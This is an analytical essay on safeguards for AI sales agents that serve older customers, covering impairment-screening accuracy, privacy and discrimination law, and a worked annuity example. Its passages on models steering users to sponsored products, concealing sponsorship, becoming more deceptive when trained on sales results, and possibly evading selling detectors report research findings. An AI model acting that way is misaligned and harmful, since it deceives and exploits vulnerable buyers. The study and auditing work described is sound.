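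The European withdrawal button protects buyers from being talked out of cancelling better than most rules do, because they don't have to speak to anyone. American law offers less protection. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down an FTC rule that would have required companies to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up. Even that rule would not have given buyers a right to cancel a single purchase. An older customer who bought by phone will often try to cancel by phone, and whether she succeeds may depend on how the company instructs its agent to respond when she hesitates.

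## Should protection depend on a customer's age?

Age is a good reason to give older buyers extra rights, such as more time to cancel, but a poor reason to make buying harder for them, because most can look after their own interests. Protections that slow a sale down should usually depend on the risk of the purchase rather than on the buyer's age or signs that her memory is failing. Software can look for such signs in a caller's voice, but it makes many mistakes, and a seller could use the results to find customers who are easy to persuade.

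### A fixed age

A fixed age makes a rule easy to apply and makes clear whom it covers. Under a rule such as California's 30-day return period for annuities, nobody has to test the buyer's memory or argue about what the seller noticed. The rule also covers people with undiagnosed cognitive decline, including those who don't know they have it.

Age is also a useful clue to cognitive impairment. Kiyoshige, Ogata and colleagues (2025), in *Developing and testing AI-based voice biomarker models to detect cognitive impairment*, studied 1,461 older people in Japan and tested their models on 482 of them. Each model's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen impaired person above a randomly chosen unimpaired one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. A model using only age and sex scored 0.80, and one using only the voice scored 0.81.

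The mix of people in the study may have made age look more useful than it is. Of the 482 people, 172 attended adult day centres. Their average age was about 85, and 81% were impaired. The other 310 came from a city's telephone survey. They were about six years younger on average, and 21% were impaired. A model could do fairly well just by telling the two groups apart.

The main objection to a fixed age is that it treats a practising accountant of 70 like a woman of 70 with early dementia, and does nothing for a man who develops dementia at 58. Every age limit has this fault, but it matters less when the rule only adds a right. The accountant loses almost nothing if she has 30 days to return an annuity she intends to keep. A rule that made her wait two days or bring a relative to the call would inconvenience her solely because of her age.

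### Signs that a customer is struggling

If agents responded to signs that an individual customer needs help, they could help that customer and leave everyone else alone. Some signs are obvious from the conversation. In one version of Ruth Lowe's story, she asks the same question five times and mistakes the insurer's agent for her late husband's broker. An agent can respond to this confusion without guessing at a diagnosis.

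Speech screening is difficult because many people in early decline sound well and some healthy people sound confused. Ruth, who is grieving and short of sleep, might hesitate and repeat herself even if her memory is sound. Supporters of screening can reply that people are poor at spotting decline too. *Acoustic Analysis of Primary Care Patient-provider Conversations to Screen for Cognitive Impairment* (Colonel, Becker and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which doctors relying on a routine history and examination missed up to 76% of impaired patients.

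Colonel and his colleagues tested whether software could do better by analysing ordinary conversation. They recorded 787 people aged 55 and over during visits to their doctors in New York. None had a diagnosis of impairment, but a standard test found it in about one in five. The software worked in four steps:

1. It cut each recording into 30-second pieces.
2. It used Whisper, a speech-recognition model, to turn the sound of each piece into a set of numbers.
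3. It estimated from those numbers how likely it was that the patient was impaired.
4. It combined the estimates into one score for each patient and flagged everyone above a threshold.

This method does not use the meaning of the words. In a simpler model that the researchers could inspect, uneven pauses were one sign of impairment. The best screening version used recordings of both patient and doctor, so it may have partly detected how doctors speak to patients who are struggling. An AI agent might not change its voice in the same way, and the software would then lose that clue.

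Other systems analyse what people say. Jafari, Andrew and Rockwood (2025), in *Diagnostic utility of speech-based biomarkers in mild cognitive impairment*, reviewed 54 studies of speech features such as vocabulary, sentence structure and pauses. Many of the studies asked people to retell a story, describe a picture or list words. For *PROCESS-2* (2026), a collection of recordings for this kind of research, a virtual agent led people through similar tasks. A broker's agent could ask a caller to repeat the main terms of a plan, which would check her understanding but also resemble a memory test.

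Language models can also look for signs of decline in a transcript, with modest results so far. Gautam, Sargent and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational AI for Perceived Cognitive Decline Screening in Older Adults*, had a chatbot conduct written interviews with 153 Americans aged 55 and over about their lives. The best method for analysing the interviews used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and classified 23 of 31 people correctly in the final test, compared with 20 if it had answered "no decline" every time. It was predicting whether people believed they were declining, rather than whether they actually were. Questionnaires and short cognitive tasks predicted that belief better than the interviews did.

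### A thousand callers

Suppose 1,000 people call a broker and 100 of them are impaired. A detector that catches 80% of the impaired callers and wrongly flags 10% of the others would flag 80 people correctly and 90 wrongly, and miss 20 who are impaired. More than half of the people it flags would be unimpaired, even though the detector sounds accurate.

These rates are illustrative, and most published rates are worse. The table applies several of the published rates to the same 1,000 callers. One comes from a British study of 55 stroke survivors who talked to a virtual agent. *A Systematic Review of Natural Language Processing Techniques* includes that study.

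| Source of the rates | Impaired people caught | Others wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Missed | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 80% | 10% | 80 | 90 | 20 | 47% |
| Kiyoshige and colleagues, voice only | 75% | 17% | 75 | 153 | 25 | 33% |
| Jafari and colleagues, pooled studies | 80% | 23% | 80 | 207 | 20 | 28% |
| Stroke survivors and a virtual agent | 75% | 27% | 75 | 243 | 25 | 24% |
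| Colonel and colleagues, second group of patients | 68% | 36% | 68 | 328 | 32 | 17% |

The last row is probably the best guide to a sales call, because it comes from natural conversation with people who had no diagnosis. Colonel and his colleagues trained their software in New York and tested it on 179 patients in Chicago. They report that 30% of its flags were correct, which is higher than the table's 17% because impairment was more common among their patients than among the table's hypothetical callers.

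Jafari and colleagues' pooled figures, which look more reassuring, may not apply to a sales call. Many of the underlying studies were small and used set tasks. One study identified only 44% of impaired people and another identified 89%, yet the review reports no more variation between studies than chance would explain.

A company can move the threshold, but reducing one kind of mistake increases the other. In New York, Colonel and colleagues' software caught 83% of impaired patients and wrongly flagged 56% of the others. Adding other information can help, though a similar tradeoff can remain. When Kiyoshige and colleagues added age and sex to the voice model, it caught 88% of impaired people instead of 75%, but false flags rose from 17% to 25%.

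The harm from false flags depends on what the agent does next. If it only explains the plan again more slowly, 90 false flags do very little harm, but if it refuses to sell, it turns away 90 competent people because of how they sounded, even though they wanted the plan.

### When the same score finds an easy sale

In the illustration, 10% of all callers are impaired, compared with 47% of flagged callers. If a seller offered its worst annuity only to flagged callers, each offer would be almost five times as likely to reach an impaired person as it would be if the seller offered the annuity to everyone.

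The errors that make a detector unreliable for protecting customers matter much less to a firm that wants to exploit them. A protective firm that wrongly flags someone may insult a good customer, while an exploitative firm that does so has only made one offer that a competent person will probably refuse.

This could happen without anyone planning it. A company that trains its agent on its own sales results might end up with an agent that presses harder after a long pause, because people who paused tended to buy. The company's records would contain no list of flagged customers and no mention of dementia.

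European data-protection law restricts both uses. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally bans processing health data, with narrow exceptions such as explicit consent. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026) explains that the EU's Court of Justice has extended this protection to data from which a company can infer sensitive facts. A score for memory loss would therefore probably count as health data, even if the customer never mentioned her health.

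An insurer that wants to protect Ruth faces the same ban as one that wants to exploit her. It could ask for her consent, but people with failing judgement may be unable to give valid consent. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 has an exception that can allow a firm to use health data without consent to protect the finances of someone who is less able to do so herself because of illness or disability.

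American privacy law is patchier. The federal health-privacy law, HIPAA, covers health insurers and companies that handle patient data for them, so it may apply to calls about a Medicare plan but not to the sale of an annuity. Washington State's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company infers with an algorithm, and lets people sue. But it exempts data covered by federal financial-privacy law, which may exclude much of what an annuity insurer holds.

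Discrimination law governs how a firm may act on its inference that a customer is impaired. The Americans with Disabilities Act bans many businesses that serve the public from discriminating against people who are disabled or whom the business wrongly regards as disabled. A broker that turned away all 170 flagged callers might face claims from the 90 who are unimpaired as well as the 80 who are impaired, although courts disagree about how far the Act covers businesses without physical premises.

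That Act does not cover age, and no general federal law bans age discrimination in ordinary sales. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans it in lending but lets lenders favour applicants aged 62 and over. This fits the distinction between helping older customers and putting obstacles in their way. Britain's Equality Act 2010 protects adult customers from unjustified age discrimination but has a broad exception for financial services.

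### The risk of the purchase

A rule based on the purchase rather than the customer's age would protect both a distraught man of 45 and a widow of 79. The seller can tell how large and how long Ruth's commitment would be before the sale, even if she sounds well.

Such a rule also delays fewer people. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 callers are about to make a purchase like Ruth's, and 10% of them are impaired, the same share as among all callers. A compulsory pause would delay 45 unimpaired buyers and protect 5 impaired ones. If all 1,000 callers were over 65, an age rule that delayed every purchase would delay 900 unimpaired people to reach the 100 who are impaired.

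One objection is that the other 95 impaired callers get no extra protection, and some of them may lose money in small amounts. A woman who forgets her last order and buys the same $40 vitamins every week would spend more than $2,000 a year without making a large purchase. A shop could deal with this by adding up her stored orders.

Risk also depends on the buyer's finances. Some people can easily afford a $15,000 purchase that would ruin others, and a seller can't tell which buyers are at risk without asking about their finances. Annuity sellers generally have to ask. For other products, a rule could be based on the price, the length of the commitment and the cost of leaving, which are the same for everyone.

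Price would be a poor guide for Medicare plans, so the rule would have to be based on other losses, such as having a doctor outside the network or having to give up a Medigap policy. A screening agent that asks about doctors and medicines already collects some of this information.

### What competent older buyers could lose

Most older customers are competent, and they are free to buy things that their children think foolish. Protection that treats them all as fragile can be ageist and can also exclude them. If every sale to a person over 65 took two days longer, some companies would put less effort into serving older people. AARP's consumer policy statement, *Chapter 9 Introduction*, describes a fair market as one in which older adults "have the power to make informed choices". AARP expects AI to bring them better products but warns that companies can also use it in invasive or discriminatory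 ways.

A poorly designed rule could also deprive older customers of the prompt answers and easy comparisons that AI agents can give. If a law required every caller over 70 to be sent to a human, those callers could wait in a queue while younger people got immediate help. ECC-Net has the opposite concern, that vulnerable people won't be able to get past chatbots. Letting customers of any age reach a person when they want one would solve both problems.

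The autonomy objection is strong against refusing a sale but weaker against a short delay. If Ruth has to wait two days before committing three-quarters of her savings, she still makes the decision herself, and the wait may even make her choice more autonomous.

No survey appears to have asked older people which trigger for protection they would prefer. The closest evidence is a 2025 University of Michigan poll about AI in general, in which about nine in ten Americans aged 50 and over wanted to know when information came from AI. eHealth's survey result on interest in AI phone agents does not show what protection older people want.

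A useful survey would describe the drawbacks of protection as well as its benefits. It could ask people whether they would accept a two-day wait for large purchases, and whether they would let a company's software listen for signs of memory loss. It could also ask people, while they are still well enough to answer, what they would want if their memory began to fail.

### Privacy, and the argument that anyone can be vulnerable

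Industry groups object most strongly to protections triggered by a customer's individual circumstances. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership points out that a person's health or finances may get better or worse, and that an advertisement may be harmful only to someone with an addiction. A company that had to avoid exploiting vulnerable people might therefore keep collecting data on their health, income, behaviour and psychological traits. It might also avoid technologies that protect privacy, because they would hide the information it needed for its checks. CCIA reports that participants raised similar concerns at a meeting it held in Brussels in September 2026.

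This is a good argument against a duty to search for vulnerable customers. But the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the proposed Digital Fairness Act's rules on personalised advertising and pricing don't create such a duty.

The privacy argument is also less convincing from a company that already studies its customers in order to sell to them. A firm that measures hesitation to time its offers can't credibly claim that privacy prevents it from noticing confusion. According to a European Commission review that the Centre for Information Policy Leadership cites, 37% of consumers had the impression that a company knew about their vulnerabilities and used them commercially. The think tank rightly stresses "impression", since consumers can't see how a company uses their data.

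Consumer groups argue that anyone can be vulnerable in some situations. A healthy 40-year-old man arranging his father's funeral may agree to things he would normally question. An age rule would not protect him, and a detector trained on dementia probably wouldn't either. BEUC therefore wants the law's basic idea of a consumer to allow for such vulnerability, and Domínguez de Olazábal criticises the Digital Fairness Act for relying too much on users to resist manipulation.

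If the law treats everyone as potentially vulnerable, however, it may give no priority to those at greatest risk. Someone with early memory loss needs more help than a tired person who will feel better tomorrow. Lawmakers could meet this objection by banning the worst sales practices for all customers and giving older buyers more time to cancel.

Industry and consumer groups disagree less than their rhetoric suggests, and mainly about how much to ban. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership wants lawmakers to define and ban manipulative practices instead of classifying people, and BEUC wants stronger protection for everyone. Rules about conduct are easier to enforce against an AI sales agent than rules that classify customers, because a regulator can test the agent without anyone's medical records.

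## What safeguards should a deployed sales agent carry?

The most important safeguard for an AI agent that sells to older people is to describe competing products even-handedly. The agent should also delay any purchase that would be hard to reverse until the customer has had time to think and a qualified person has reviewed it. Experiments support even-handed descriptions fairly well. Evidence from a British rule on car insurance shows that a short pause changes what people buy, but not that it leaves them better off. Most other safeguards are cheap and sensible, but nobody appears to have tested them on older customers talking to an AI agent.

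The table follows the order of a sale. "Evidence" means researchers have tested the safeguard or something close to it, and "judgement" means only argument supports it.

| Stage | Safeguard | Basis | Main cost | Does a law require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Rewards that don't depend on sales alone | Judgement, with some support from simulations | Some lost sales | Partly, for annuities and securities |
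| Before | A list of forbidden tactics | Evidence for some tactics, judgement for others | Some lost sales | Partly, under Medicare and EU rules |
| Before | Tests with simulated and real customers | Evidence that tests find faults | Staff time and payments to volunteers | Rarely, though British guidance expects tests |
| During | Saying that the agent is AI | Judgement | One sentence | In the EU and some US states |
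| During | Disclosing commission | Evidence that it does little alone | One sentence | For annuities and securities, in outline |
| During | Fixed wording for required statements | Judgement | A stiffer conversation | Medicare requires some statements |
| During | Even-handed descriptions | Evidence | Lost income from promotions | Medicare bans steering |
| During | The customer explains the purchase back | Evidence from medicine | A few minutes | No general duty |
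| During | A pause before large commitments | Evidence that it changes choices | Delay and lost sales | For a few products |
| During | Transfer to a person | Judgement | Staff | For some online financial sales in the EU |
| During | A trusted contact | Judgement | Some privacy | US brokerage firms must ask for one |
| After | A written summary | Judgement | Printing and postage | Depends on the product |
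| After | Easy cancellation | Some evidence | Lost revenue | For most online sales in the EU |
| After | Stored recordings and transcripts | Judgement | Storage and privacy risks | For Medicare sales calls |
| After | Complaints and cancellations by age | Judgement | Analysis | British financial firms must compare groups of customers |

### Before launch

A deployer first has to decide what counts as success. According to Owens and Law, Walmart's chief executive told investors in April 2026 that shoppers who used its assistant, Sparky, spent roughly 35% more than those who didn't. People with a lot to buy may be more likely to open the assistant, so the figure doesn't prove that Sparky raised their spending. But a team that has to report such a figure will look for ways to increase it.

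A safer measure would count a sale only if the customer keeps the product past the cancellation period and can still describe it correctly a week after buying it. The seller would lose some sales and test more slowly, because results would take weeks. This proposal rests mostly on judgement, although in one simulation models trained on sales results became more deceptive. American rules already limit how firms reward people for sales. The model regulation on annuities and Regulation Best Interest both require firms to eliminate sales contests and quotas that promote particular products for a limited period. Training software to maximise sales of one annuity creates much the same incentive, but without a time limit.

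The deployer should also list the tactics the agent may never use. A reasonable list would include false urgency, disparaging the alternatives, discouraging the customer from consulting anyone else, using grief or fear to sell, and asking again after a clear refusal. The evidence is strongest for banning disparagement of alternatives. In Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment, models that had to conceal their persuasion steered fewer shoppers than models that persuaded openly, and differences in their tactics accounted for 57% of that gap. Banning one-sided caveats about the alternatives would therefore probably reduce steering but not end it. The case against false urgency and discouraging outside advice rests on court decisions such as Odorizzi, since nobody seems to have measured how much either tactic adds to an AI agent's sales.

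An instruction may not be enough to control an agent's behaviour. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, asked 23 models to help people book flights, with a mild suggestion to favour sponsoring airlines. Given two flights to choose from, 18 of the models recommended the sponsored one more than half the time, though it cost nearly twice as much. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the test on twelve models. OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials, and in 26% when its instructions told it to consider only the customer's interests. GPT-4o is an old model, and the GPT-5 models in the original study responded more strongly to such instructions. Even so, a deployer should have a second program check the agent's replies against the list, ideally before the customer hears them.

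Companies can also use Wu and colleagues' scenarios to test an agent before launch. A tester could ask to join a named plan and see whether the agent brings up a sponsored one, or ask about a sponsored plan with an obvious flaw. The tester could also pose as a retired man who is short of money and see whether the agent offers him an expensive loan. An agent that behaves well in one test may not behave well in another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the more expensive flight in only 28% of trials, but when it suggested a sponsored alternative to someone who had asked for a different airline, it didn't disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that companies should test each model individually.

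Testers should vary the caller's circumstances too. In Maier and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an even older model, recommended the sponsored flight to people with $500 in 10% to 15% of trials and to people with $200,000 in about 90%. This pattern has some logic, since overpaying hurts a rich traveller less. But many retired people have savings that need to last for decades, and an agent that hears about those savings might recommend more expensive products.

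The tests need checking too. Maier and colleagues used AI models to judge the replies, and in an early version one judge ran out of space before giving its verdict, so the share of sponsored recommendations came out at 4.7%. The corrected figure was 65%, and two other judges' figures for the same replies were 47% and 71%. People should therefore mark a sample of replies by hand. The number of test calls also matters. If 100 simulated calls contain no forbidden tactic, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, which would mean about 6,300 calls a month for an agent as busy as MyPlanAdvocate's. After 3,000 calls without one, that upper figure falls to about 210 a month.

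Simulated callers can't replace older people in tests of a sales agent. In Regal's *How eHealth Elevated the Medicare Experience with Always-On Voice AI*, an engineer explains that the software copes with a yes or a no but fails when a caller elaborates "beyond the question asked". A language model can imitate a rambling caller, but whoever writes its instructions is guessing how a confused person talks. Volunteers of different ages, some with mild impairment, could instead use the agent to choose between invented plans, one of which is clearly best for them. Recruiting them would cost money and require care over consent, but the test would show directly whether the agent led any group to make worse choices.

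A deployer also has to repeat the tests when the underlying model changes. Maier and colleagues reported 45% for GPT-4o, compared with about 71% implied by the earlier study, and they suspect that OpenAI had changed the model without changing its name.

### During the call

The agent should open with two sentences saying that it is AI, whom it works for, and how the company earns money from a sale. This disclosure corrects any impression that the agent is an impartial adviser. It probably won't change many decisions, since labels had no clear effect in the e-book experiment, but a customer who doesn't know these things has no reason to ask for a human or be skeptical of the agent's advice.

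A language model phrases things differently each time, which is risky for legally required statements. Regal's software lets a deployer mark passages that the agent must "say exactly", and it handles checks such as plan eligibility with ordinary code. This prevents garbled or missing disclaimers, but the deployer still has to decide where in the call to put them. Older people tend to remember a claim better than its limits, so the fixed passage should contain both, as in "This plan covers dental work, up to two cleanings a year." In mid-2026 Regal also introduced a feature that changes the agent's pace when a caller asks. Someone who is struggling to follow may not think to ask, so the agent should offer to slow down.

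An even-handed description covers the same points for every product, in the same order and at about the same length, and includes each one's main drawback. The deployer can monitor this by counting words and caveats. Maier and colleagues tested a similar approach from the customer's side by adding a sentence to the traveller's request that asked the assistant to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Across ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. They fell to zero for two OpenAI models. Asking the assistant to act as an independent adviser worked much less well, with the rate still at 20% in the open-weight models.

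A clear criterion, rather than the table, may account for most of the improvement, because the rate was 2.4% when travellers simply asked for the cheapest acceptable flight. Price is an adequate criterion for choosing between two similar flights but a poor one for health plans, which an agent would do better to rank by expected yearly cost, given the customer's own doctors and medicines.

Maier and colleagues want schools to teach people to ask for such comparisons. That would help confident users, but a woman of 80 who has barely heard of chatbots won't know to ask, and nobody can see a table over the phone. A deployer could build the comparison into every sale and send the table by post or text message, though it would lose some of the money suppliers pay for promotion. An agent that represents a single insurer has no rival products to compare, so it should tell the customer this and direct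 them to an independent comparison.

Before completing a sale, the agent can ask the customer to explain the purchase in her own words. Doctors and nurses use this method, known as teach-back, to check that patients have understood them. *Teach-back* (Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 studies and found benefits in a wide range of settings, though the quality of the studies was mixed. The gains can be small. In a trial with 575 patients, reported in *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (Fink, Prochazka and colleagues, 2010), those who repeated the information back scored 71% on a test of understanding, compared with 68% for the others.

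The agent should check that a customer understands the plan by asking about a cost or a limit, such as "If you needed $20,000 next year, what would happen?", rather than asking why they like it. If the customer answers incorrectly twice, the agent should stop selling to them for the day and offer to connect them with a person. Some customers will find the question patronising, but asking buyers of every age avoids singling anyone out.

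For a large or long commitment, the agent should wait a day or two before completing the sale. During that time, the seller should hold the price, and the agent should not contact the customer unless she gets in touch first. The rule would need an exception just before an enrolment deadline, when a delay could leave someone without cover.

A customer should be able to reach a person by asking once, and the AI agent should transfer the call without being asked if she seems seriously confused. Regal reports that eHealth introduced "cold" transfers at busy times, which send callers to a licensed human agent with a summary from the software but no introduction. This is quick, but if the summary omits that the caller repeated a question or mentioned a recent death, the human agent starts without that information. Humans who earn commission may also press harder than the software, so whoever reviews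 a doubtful sale should earn nothing from completing it.

The agent could also invite every customer to name a trusted contact. An automatic rule would work better than relying on the seller's staff to call that person. For example, a customer could choose at the outset to have the company send her daughter a copy of the papers for any large purchase. Customers should be free to refuse or to change the name, because relatives exploit older people too.

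### After the sale

Within a day of a sale, the company should send the customer one page with the product, the price, the main drawback and the last day to cancel. The software should copy these facts from the contract rather than write them itself, so that it can't leave out anything that might discourage the customer. The page helps customers who forget the call and lets a visiting relative read the terms. If the customer wants to cancel, the agent should cancel the sale before asking any questions. The company should also keep the audio and transcript and give the customer copies on request. It needs to store these records securely because they contain conversations about health and money.

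Tracking complaint and cancellation rates by age can reveal problems that are hard to see in the overall rate. If 4% of 2,000 buyers aged 65 to 74 cancel, and so do 8% of 200 buyers over 85, the overall rate is 4.4%, and a manager who looks only at that figure will miss the higher rate in the older group. A low rate may only mean that people forgot their purchase, so the company could also call a random sample of buyers a week after the sale and ask what they bought.

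Software could help search the transcripts for hidden selling. Deol, Contro and Brandão (2025), in *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?*, used a language model to write 630 conversations between a chatbot and people from five age groups, including the elderly. The person asked for a recommendation in a third of them, the chatbot slipped one in unasked in another third, and it sold nothing in the rest. GPT-4 sorted 86.4% of the conversations correctly after seeing one example of each kind, but only 65.4% without examples. A much smaller model of about 400 megabytes sorted 78.6% correctly. Deol and colleagues suggest that a model of that size could run on the customer's device, which would protect her privacy.

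This detector would be most useful for companion devices and general assistants, where an unrequested offer is a warning sign. It would miss most steering in a call to a broker, because the caller has asked for a recommendation. The conversations were also artificial. Deol and colleagues acknowledge that companies could misuse such work to train chatbots to evade detection. For Medicare calls, it would make more sense to compare how the agent describes each plan, as Salvi and colleagues did with the books.

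### Ruth Lowe's annuity, with the safeguards on

In the original example, Ruth bought a poor annuity on her third late-night call to a truthful, unhurried agent. With the safeguards in place, the calls might go as follows.

On the first call, the agent tells Ruth that it is an AI, that it sells only this insurer's annuities, and that the insurer profits if she buys one. She still tells it about her husband's death. This is fairly likely, since Regal says callers open up more to well-built voice agents than to human staff. The agent offers condolences but is not allowed to use the death to sell. So far the safeguards have changed little, because the original agent didn't exploit her grief either.

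On the third call, Ruth asks to buy. The agent mentions the withdrawal charge in the same sentence as the income and says it hasn't compared rival products. Then it asks what would happen if she needed $20,000 next year for a new roof. Ruth, who has hardly slept, says she would take the money out of the annuity. The agent explains the charge again, and this time she answers correctly.

The agent still can't complete the sale, because the purchase would tie up three-quarters of Ruth's savings for ten years. It holds the rate and arranges for a licensed person to call her two days later, in the daytime. It suggests that her daughter join the call, and Ruth agrees. The licensed person sees Ruth's age, her savings and the length of the commitment, and under the best-interest rule for annuities should propose a smaller sum, a shorter term or no annuity. This review is most likely to prevent the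 sale. The pause helps mainly by giving her daughter time to find out that other companies pay more.

If Ruth buys the annuity after all, she receives a one-page summary that gives the last day of her 30-day return period, and the agent will cancel the purchase if she asks.

A bad sale could still get through. Ruth will still be grieving after two days, and a reviewer who works for the insurer may approve the purchase out of habit. The agent has admitted that it made no comparison, but it hasn't told her that rivals pay more. A $15,000 purchase might have fallen below the threshold for a pause, so she could have bought the same annuity in one call. She could then have bought more the next month, unless the insurer added up her purchases. Even if Ruth were rested and well informed, she might answer every question correctly, hear her daughter's objections and still buy it. No check on the conversation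 would stop that sale, so the insurer would have to decide whether to offer this annuity to 79-year-olds.

### What developers, standards and consumer groups ask for

A company that builds its agent on someone else's model has to accept the developer's rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* treats a personalised recommendation to buy an annuity as high-risk. A qualified person, licensed where the law requires it, must review the recommendation and be able to change it before the customer receives it, and the customer must be told that AI helped produce it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved, and ban automating high-stakes financial and insurance transactions without human review. Ruth's original purchase, which no employee saw, would probably have broken both companies'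 rules.

Anthropic's policy covers advice on Medicare plans less clearly. Its insurance category includes pricing, claims and coverage decisions but doesn't mention helping someone choose a plan. OpenAI's rule on licensed advice fits better, since states require a licence to sell these plans.

Anthropic and OpenAI both ban manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. Anthropic's wording resembles the EU AI Act's but applies even without significant harm. Anthropic also requires every consumer-facing agent to disclose that it is AI, which most American states don't. It bars systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and OpenAI bars profiling people to infer sensitive attributes. A seller that secretly scored callers for memory loss to find easy buyers would probably break either developer's rules.

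These policies are stricter than the law in several respects, but customers have no obvious way to enforce them. A developer can restrict or cut off a company that breaks its rules, but only if it notices the violation, and a polite, one-sided comparison of health plans may look like ordinary use. A deployer can also avoid the policies by running an open-weight model on its own computers.

ISO 22458, the international standard on consumer vulnerability, came out in 2022, before the current generation of AI agents. It sets requirements and guidelines for inclusive service by organisations of any size, and covers company culture, service design, and how to identify and respond to customers in vulnerable situations. It treats vulnerability as something that can affect anyone, perhaps only temporarily. Compliance is voluntary, though a company can ask an outside body to certify its compliance.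 The standard relies heavily on trained staff, so a deployer has to work out for itself what should replace them when no employee is on the call.

Consumer groups are more concerned with whose interests the agent serves. Consumer Reports' *Building Consumer Agency* argues that agents with a strong "duty of loyalty" could help people make better choices, while agents under corporate control could work subtly against them. Consumer Reports also plans to test benchmarks that measure loyalty. Consumer groups worry about pricing too. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* warns that an agent may know more than the seller about what a person is willing to pay. Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* calls such agents a "dream scenario for surveillance pricing", which means setting prices from what a company knows about each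 buyer. A deployer could partly address this concern by keeping what customers confide out of any system that sets their prices.

### Who should the agent work for?

All the safeguards above leave the agent under the control of a seller that has reasons to bias it. Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendation from promotion. One program could rank products by the customer's needs, without access to commissions or sponsorship deals, and paid promotions would appear elsewhere as advertising. Tests by Maier and colleagues offer some indirect support. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's recommendations by at most seven percentage points, so the suggestion to favour sponsors seems to have mattered more than the size of the commission. A program that never receives such a suggestion should be less biased. But nobody has tested the separation, which Salvi and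 colleagues list as future work, and a company could still bias the recommendations by choosing which products the program ranks. Separation also would not help Ruth, because her insurer sells only its own annuities.

Salvi and colleagues also propose independent audits of agents' instructions and behaviour. An auditor could put the same test callers through every large broker's agent and publish the results, along with its methods, because the choice of AI judge can change a score so much. An auditor paid by the deployer has a motive to be lenient. Developers' rules could also obstruct audits. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing", and it is unclear whether this covers outsiders testing a broker's agent built on an OpenAI model.

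A duty of loyalty would go further. In an article for The Capitol Forum, Owens and Law propose holding AI agents to agency law, the common-law duties that human agents owe their clients. Their example is an estate agent, who can't represent both the buyer and the seller, although many American states do allow this if both consent. An AI agent that books a holiday would have to find the cheapest flight that meets the traveller's criteria, even if the agent's maker would earn more from another flight.

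Owens and Law expect companies to object that their systems are too complex for anyone to specify or guarantee loyalty. They reply that such complexity would be an argument against deploying the agents, not against regulating them. The reply is persuasive when a company has promised to act for the customer, but it is still hard to say what loyalty requires when, as with health plans, the cheapest choice may not be the best. Owens and Law also accept that a duty of loyalty would probably not be enough without privacy protection and antitrust enforcement.

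*Consumer Agents* (2026), in the Washington University Law Review, suggests more narrowly that the law may want to place a fiduciary duty on some of those who help consumers. It points out that traditional consumer law expects the same conduct from these helpers as from sellers, although consumers may trust their helpers too much or be unable to judge how well they perform.

A suitability duty is weaker than a duty of loyalty. The product has to fit the customer's needs, but if several fit, the seller can recommend the one that pays it most. The best-interest rules for annuities and securities are stricter because the seller may not put its own income first. For an agent that openly represents one insurer, a best-interest duty is probably the most that lawmakers can sensibly require, since full loyalty might oblige it to send Ruth to a competitor. A shopping assistant that offers to find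 her the right product gives her reason to expect loyalty. Medicare brokers are the hardest case because they offer to help people choose but are paid by insurers. A strict ban on conflicts of interest would end that business model, while a weaker duty would leave the incentives of the broker's AI agent unchanged.
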